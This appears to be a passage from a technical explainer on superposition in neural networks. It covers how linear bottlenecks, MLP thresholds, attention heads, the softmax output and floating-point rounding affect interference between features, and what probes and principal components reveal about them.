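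Both kinds of compression rely on feature combinations that don't occur, and the disagreement is partly about whether the difference between them matters. In the three-feature data, the missing combinations confine the samples to a plane, so a linear map can discard the perpendicular direction without loss. Sparse independent features vary along every axis, though seldom along many at once, so no direction is empty. Olah describes the rare combinations as holes in which a network can store further features. The covariance matrix doesn't capture these holes, so a purely linear model can't use them.

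The overlap condition has a weakness when the decoder can differ from the encoder. An encoder can give x₁ and x₂ perpendicular directions and ignore x₃, and the decoder can then compute x₃ from the other two, so the network reconstructs all three features perfectly without overlap. Because the features are correlated, this is a counterexample to Shi and colleagues' statement that no perpendicular arrangement can make more features readable than it has dimensions. Their measure of benefit, which allows any linear decoder, is zero for this example. For the pair with correlation 0.6, it is 0.24, the difference between the losses of 0.64 and 0.4. Overlap can therefore help a linear model, but recovering more features than there are dimensions doesn't prove that overlap helped.

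Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argued that geometry reflecting correlations isn't part of superposition, because the hypothesis explains why directions overlap but not why the days of the week form a circle in the right order. One reader replied that the correlations between all pairs of features determine their arrangement apart from a rotation, so the circle might simply reflect those correlations. The bag-of-words results support this explanation for month words, but the modular addition network shows that it can't explain every circle.

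*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons for interference. Interference is incidental when unrelated features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" might. It is structural when features share dimensions because the data relate them, like the days of the week. An analyst would want to undo the first kind, but undoing the second would lose information about how the features are related.

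The overlap definition is more useful for describing a trained network. It identifies features that a linear readout can recover despite their overlap, and it implies that changing one may change others. For example, adding the direction of x₁ to the hidden vector raises the first output by 0.75, lowers the second by 0.25 and raises the third by 0.35 for any input. The count of independent quantities is more useful for questions about capacity. By that count, a linear bottleneck of width m can carry at most m freely varying numbers, and a nonlinear decoder is worth adding only if the data have structure that their covariances don't capture.

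## Which parts of a network can use superposition

An autoencoder has one bottleneck and one readout, so it is easy to see whether a nonlinearity comes after the shared dimensions. A larger network has many linear and nonlinear steps, but the same reasoning applies to each part. Linear steps can carry superposed features but can't remove the interference between them. For sparse, uncorrelated features, sharing dimensions therefore helps only if a nonlinear step comes between where the network stores the features and where it uses them.

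### Storing and reading features in a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector called the residual stream for each one. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. Addition is linear, so the residual stream can hold more features than it has dimensions, but every part that reads it also receives interference.

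The MLP (multilayer perceptron) in each layer can filter this interference. Each of its neurons takes the inner product of the residual stream with a weight vector, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity such as a ReLU. A second matrix writes the results back to the stream. The inner product is a linear readout, so it includes all the interference, but the bias and nonlinearity can then filter it, like the ReLU on the decoder's outputs in the toy models. This filters only the neuron's own output, and other parts that read the same stream still receive the interference.

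The choice of bias, which sets the threshold at which a neuron responds, can change the number of dimensions a layer needs by a factor of about four. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a layer that has to detect every pair of active features stored along random directions, with one neuron for each possible pair. Each neuron adds the readouts of its two features, so its input is near 0, 1 or 2, and it should respond only near 2. When n is very large compared with k, getting every pair right with high probability takes about 8k log n dimensions with a threshold halfway between 1 and 2, but only about 2k log n with the best threshold. Pairs with at most one active feature vastly outnumber pairs with two, so the most extreme interference usually falls on them. Moving the threshold close to 2 therefore prevents more errors than it causes.

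No nonlinearity acts on the features between one layer's neurons and the next layer's. An MLP often has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so its output matrix maps the neurons' values into fewer dimensions. The next layer's input weights then read them back. This gives the encoder, bottleneck and readout of a toy autoencoder, with the next layer's neurons supplying the nonlinearity, however many linear maps lie between the two matrices.

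Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights a₁, a₂, … to the tokens up to that point and adds

a₁EDh₁ + a₂EDh₂ + …

to the residual stream. The value matrix D reduces each vector to perhaps 64 or 128 numbers, and the output matrix E expands the result to full width. For given weights, this path is a linear bottleneck much narrower than the stream. A weight scales the signal and the interference from a token equally, so the head can choose which tokens to read but can't clean what it reads. (The weights come from a softmax, so the features that determine where a head looks do pass through a nonlinearity.) If a token's vector holds 1,000 uncorrelated features and the head passes on 64 numbers, a linear readout explains at most 6.4 percent of each feature's variance on average. Neurons in a later MLP may still recover the features if few are active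 at once.

Averaging over tokens can reduce interference without a nonlinearity. If a feature has the same value at 25 tokens and the interference at each is independent, averaging with equal weights preserves the signal and reduces the interference to a fifth. This is consistent with the limit on linear readouts, because the network stores the feature 25 times and the head reads 25m numbers instead of m.

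### The softmax at the output

No neurons follow the last linear map in a transformer. This map, the unembedding, takes the inner product of the final vector with one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits z₁, z₂, …, and the softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the vector has dimensions, so the token directions have to overlap.

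Suppose a vocabulary has 12 tokens, with directions spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle in two dimensions. To predict a token, the network sets h to that token's direction multiplied by a scale s. A token at an angle θ from the right one then has a logit of s·cos θ. The right token's logit is s, its two neighbours have 0.87s, and the opposite token has −s. Picking the largest logit gives the right answer at any positive scale, but the probabilities depend on the scale:

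| Scale s | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.998 |

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. At a scale of 50, each neighbour's logit is 6.7 below the correct token's, so its probability is about 800 times smaller.

A linear readout of the same code does badly on squared error, where the targets are 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. If all tokens are equally common, the best linear estimates are 0.25 for the right token, 0.23 for each neighbour and −0.08 for the opposite token. They explain 18 percent of the variance and leave a total squared error of 0.75. Storing two tokens exactly and dividing the remaining probability evenly among the other ten gives the same error, so, as with the equal features earlier, sharing the two dimensions among all the tokens brings no benefit.

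Language models usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token. The circle's loss is about 0.0025 at a scale of 50. The code that stores only two tokens has an average loss of at least 1.92, because on most inputs the model has to guess among ten tokens. The network is linear up to its logits. The loss supplies the nonlinearity, because its exponential turns a moderate difference between logits into a large ratio between probabilities. When the trained model generates text, the nonlinearity comes instead from choosing the largest logit or sampling from the probabilities.

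The softmax is also why a narrow attention head can copy tokens. A head that passes on 64 numbers can, in principle, carry the identity of any one of tens of thousands of tokens to the output, as long as the right token gets a clearly higher logit than the rest.

The circle works well when only one token is right. If two opposite tokens are equally likely, the ideal prediction gives each a probability of ½. But the logits of opposite tokens always add up to zero, so they can be equal only if both are zero. Each of the six opposite pairs contributes at least 2 to the sum of exponentials, so the sum is at least 12 and neither token can have a probability above 1/12. The network's best prediction is therefore to give all 12 tokens equal probability. Neighbouring tokens don't have this problem, because if h points halfway between them, their logits are both 0.97s, while the next tokens on either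 side have logits of 0.71s.

Fitting more tokens on the circle requires a larger scale, because the gap between neighbouring logits shrinks roughly with the square of the number of tokens. With 100 tokens, the scale would need to be about 3,400 to reach the same probability of 0.998. Real models don't need such a large scale because directions in a space with thousands of dimensions can be much further apart.

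### How errors build up over many layers

A nonlinearity after each bottleneck doesn't guarantee that interference stays small, because a neuron may use its nonlinearity to compute something new without removing the interference from its inputs. For binary features, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂", which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. If each readout is too high by ε, the result is 1 + 2ε when both are active and 2ε when only one is. In the second case the ReLU's input should be exactly 0, so any positive error passes through. The worst-case error therefore doubles in each such layer. After ten layers, an error of 0.001 grows to about 1, even without the new interference that each layer adds when it stores its results.

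Stopping this growth requires a function that is flat near both 0 and 1, such as

2·ReLU(r − ¼) − 2·ReLU(r − ¾).

This function is 0 for any readout r below ¼ and 1 for any readout above ¾, so it restores binary features exactly if no readout is off by more than ¼. However, it takes two neurons per feature. A network that computes in superposition has fewer neurons than features, so it has to correct errors with neurons that many features share.

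*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs networks that compute in superposition. It first shows how shared neurons can compute the "and" of every pair of n binary features when few features are active. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it responds only when at least two features in its subset are active. A linear readout recovers the result for a particular pair by averaging the outputs of the neurons that receive both features.

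Some of those neurons also respond when x₁ and x₂ are not both active. Suppose x₁ and x₇ are active and x₂ is not. A neuron that receives all three features outputs 1, which wrongly counts towards "x₁ and x₂". If a tenth of the neurons that receive x₁ and x₂ also receive x₇, the average is 0.1 instead of 0. Larger networks can use sparser subsets, which makes this overlap rarer. Hänni and colleagues show that roughly √n/ε² neurons are enough to keep the errors below ε when the inputs are themselves in superposition. Like the other estimates in their paper, this one ignores logarithmic factors.

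Repeating this layer would let the errors grow, so the network alternates it with error-correction layers. Each correction layer reduces the interference between stored features from about 1/√m to much less, and works for up to about m^1.5 features. A network with 2L layers and a width of about n^(2/3)k² can then carry out L rounds of logical operations on n features. It gives correct results on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most k features are active in every round. These estimates describe growth rates and omit factors that could be large in a network of realistic size.

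Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, explain where the exponent of 1.5 comes from. For a fixed k, the computing layer leaves errors of about 1/√m, and the correction layer can handle errors of up to about m^(1/4)/√n. The two fit together if

1/√m ≤ m^(1/4)/√n, which means n ≤ m^1.5.

A better linear readout wouldn't help much. Even if each readout recovers its own feature at the right strength, reading many more than m features linearly produces typical interference of at least about 1/√m. The exponent therefore comes from this design, which passes approximate values from layer to layer, and other designs may do better.

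Restoring exact values after each stage avoids the limit. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) constructs networks that compute n such "and" operations without error, using about √n·log n neurons and a fixed number of layers. The inputs and outputs are both in superposition, and only a fixed number of inputs can be active at once. Because the outputs are exactly 0 or 1, any number of these networks can run in sequence without errors accumulating. The number of features can grow almost as fast as m², compared with m^1.5 for the approximate design.

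Adler and Shavit also proved that no design can do much better. We can see why by counting the bits needed for a simpler task, copying n features into a new order. There are n! possible orders, so the weights must contain at least log₂(n!) bits, or roughly n log₂ n, to specify one. A network of a few m × m matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, contains only about m² bits, so its width must be at least about √(n log n). Only storing the features requires a width that grows with log n, as the earlier results on linear readouts showed.

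Thresholding works less well in small networks than these growth rates might suggest. Borobia and colleagues stored 65,536 features along random directions in 256 dimensions and set a threshold of ½ on each readout. This recovered all 65,536 values exactly in at least 95 percent of trials when two features were active, but not when three were. Raising the threshold to 0.6 achieved the same success rate with up to four active features, for the same reason that a higher threshold helped the neurons that detect pairs. Before thresholding, the readouts still had a typical error of 0.09 with two active features.

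### Signs of error correction in language models

If language models correct interference, they should respond more strongly to a change along a feature direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by rotating the residual stream in an early layer towards chosen directions and measuring the effect near the end of the network. They found that small rotations had little effect, then measured how large a rotation towards a single direction or a mixture of two had to be before the effect crossed a threshold.

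Candidate feature directions came from several methods, such as comparing average activations on prompts like "He ran home" and "She ran home". An exponent p summarises how the model responds to mixtures of directions. After adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each direction, a mixture has as much effect as a single direction when p = 2, and less when p is above 2. In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for directions from contrasting prompts and 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 1.97 for principal components and 2.02 for random directions. Five other models gave similar results for the directions from contrasting prompts.

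A linear network couldn't favour all its features in this way. If A is its matrix and v is the change to the residual stream, the squared length of the change in the output is vᵀAᵀAv. This quadratic form can set separate strengths for at most m independent directions, which is too few to favour every feature in superposition over its mixtures with other features.

The effect is small, however, since at p = 2.3 the model tolerates an even mixture only about 5 percent larger than a single direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their candidate directions probably match the true features only partly, which would weaken the effect. In a toy model with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions that had a cosine of about 0.8 with them. They also note that the model's tolerance of small changes could have another cause,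 such as a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards typical ones.

### What probes and principal components measure

Researchers often test whether a network represents a property by fitting a linear probe, a linear model that predicts the property from the network's activations. Interference affects a probe just as it affects a linear layer. In the earlier example with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the best linear probe explains only about 10 percent of each feature's variance, but applying a threshold to its output detects the feature almost perfectly. For properties that are either present or absent, classification accuracy at a well-chosen threshold is therefore more informative than R².

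Even a probe with a threshold can miss a feature that the network can use. In the earlier example of two binary features stored as h = x₁ + 2x₂, x₁ is 1 when h is 1 or 3 and 0 when h is 0 or 2. No single threshold separates these cases, but three neurons recover x₁ exactly:

ReLU(h) − 2·ReLU(h − 1) + 2·ReLU(h − 2).

A weak probe score shows that the feature is hard to read linearly, but the feature may still be present.

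A linear probe can also score well on a feature that the network does not use. Hänni and colleagues proved that when few inputs are active, a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights allows a linear readout of the "and" of every pair of inputs, even though no part of the network has learned to use these combinations. To establish that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and check that the network's behaviour changes as expected.

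Low interference is also poor evidence of learned structure. Borobia and colleagues consider the best linear readouts, each scaled to the right strength for its own feature. They show that the average squared interference in these readouts is lowest when the features share the total R² equally, with m/n each. In their tests, random directions come within 0.05 percent of this minimum. Assigning two features to each of m perpendicular directions reaches it exactly, even though no decoder could then tell apart the two features that share a direction.

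They also measured 40 released matrices of directions, from sparse autoencoders and MLP output weights. All had more interference than random directions of the same shape, ranging from 0.6 to 20 percent above the minimum. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized copy of one of the models were less than 1 percent above the minimum. The excess therefore seems to come from what the model has learned, though this comparison covers only one model. Excess interference also limits probes. As more features become active, some feature eventually becomes impossible to detect reliably with any linear readout and threshold. The released matrices reached this guaranteed failure with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random directions did. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't determine how often a probe would fail on ordinary text.

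Principal component analysis of activations finds high-variance subspaces, which need not match features, as the earlier example with two measurements showed. In the example with 10,000 features, each feature accounts for only about a ten-thousandth of the total variance, and the variance along every direction is between about 0.5 and 1.7 times the average. The top components therefore reflect small chance variations in how the random directions are spread, and mix thousands of features. Consistent with this, perturbing language models' activations along principal components had much the same effect as perturbing them along random directions.

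### Linear networks in finite-precision arithmetic

The rule depends on which steps are linear, and a computer's arithmetic is never perfectly linear. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) shows that linear networks can use this to compute nonlinear functions. In the common float32 number format, the smallest positive number stored at full precision is t = 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. Some software replaces any result closer to zero than t with zero. The sum 2.5t − 1.6t + t should be 1.9t, but adding the first two terms first gives 0.9t, which becomes zero, so the total is t. Adding the last two first gives −0.6t, which also becomes zero, so the total is 2.5t.

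OpenAI trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units and no activation functions to recognize MNIST digits. In exact arithmetic, its three matrices would be equivalent to one, but floating-point arithmetic rounds very small numbers to zero, which is a nonlinear operation. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, treats each step as linear, so its gradients don't account for this rounding. Trained this way, the network reached 92 percent accuracy on test images. OpenAI then kept the activations close to 10⁻³⁸, where the rounding occurs, and used evolution strategies, which estimate gradients by trying random changes to the weights. Test accuracy rose to 96.7 percent.

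The same rounding could filter interference in a nominally linear autoencoder. In the triangle of three features, a single active feature gives readouts of 1, −½ and −½. Multiplying these by 1.5t gives 1.5t, −0.75t and −0.75t, and the last two round to zero. Dividing by 1.5t then gives 1, 0 and 0, the same output as the ReLU decoder. The theorems about linear autoencoders don't apply to this network, because the function it computes is no longer linear.

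At ordinary scales, float32 rounding changes a number by less than one part in ten million, which is far too little to remove an interference of −½. A linear autoencoder trained in the usual way therefore behaves almost exactly as the theory predicts. A much coarser number format could filter out interference even when activations aren't tiny. For example, a format that stored only whole numbers would round readouts of 0.1 and 1.1 to 0 and 1.
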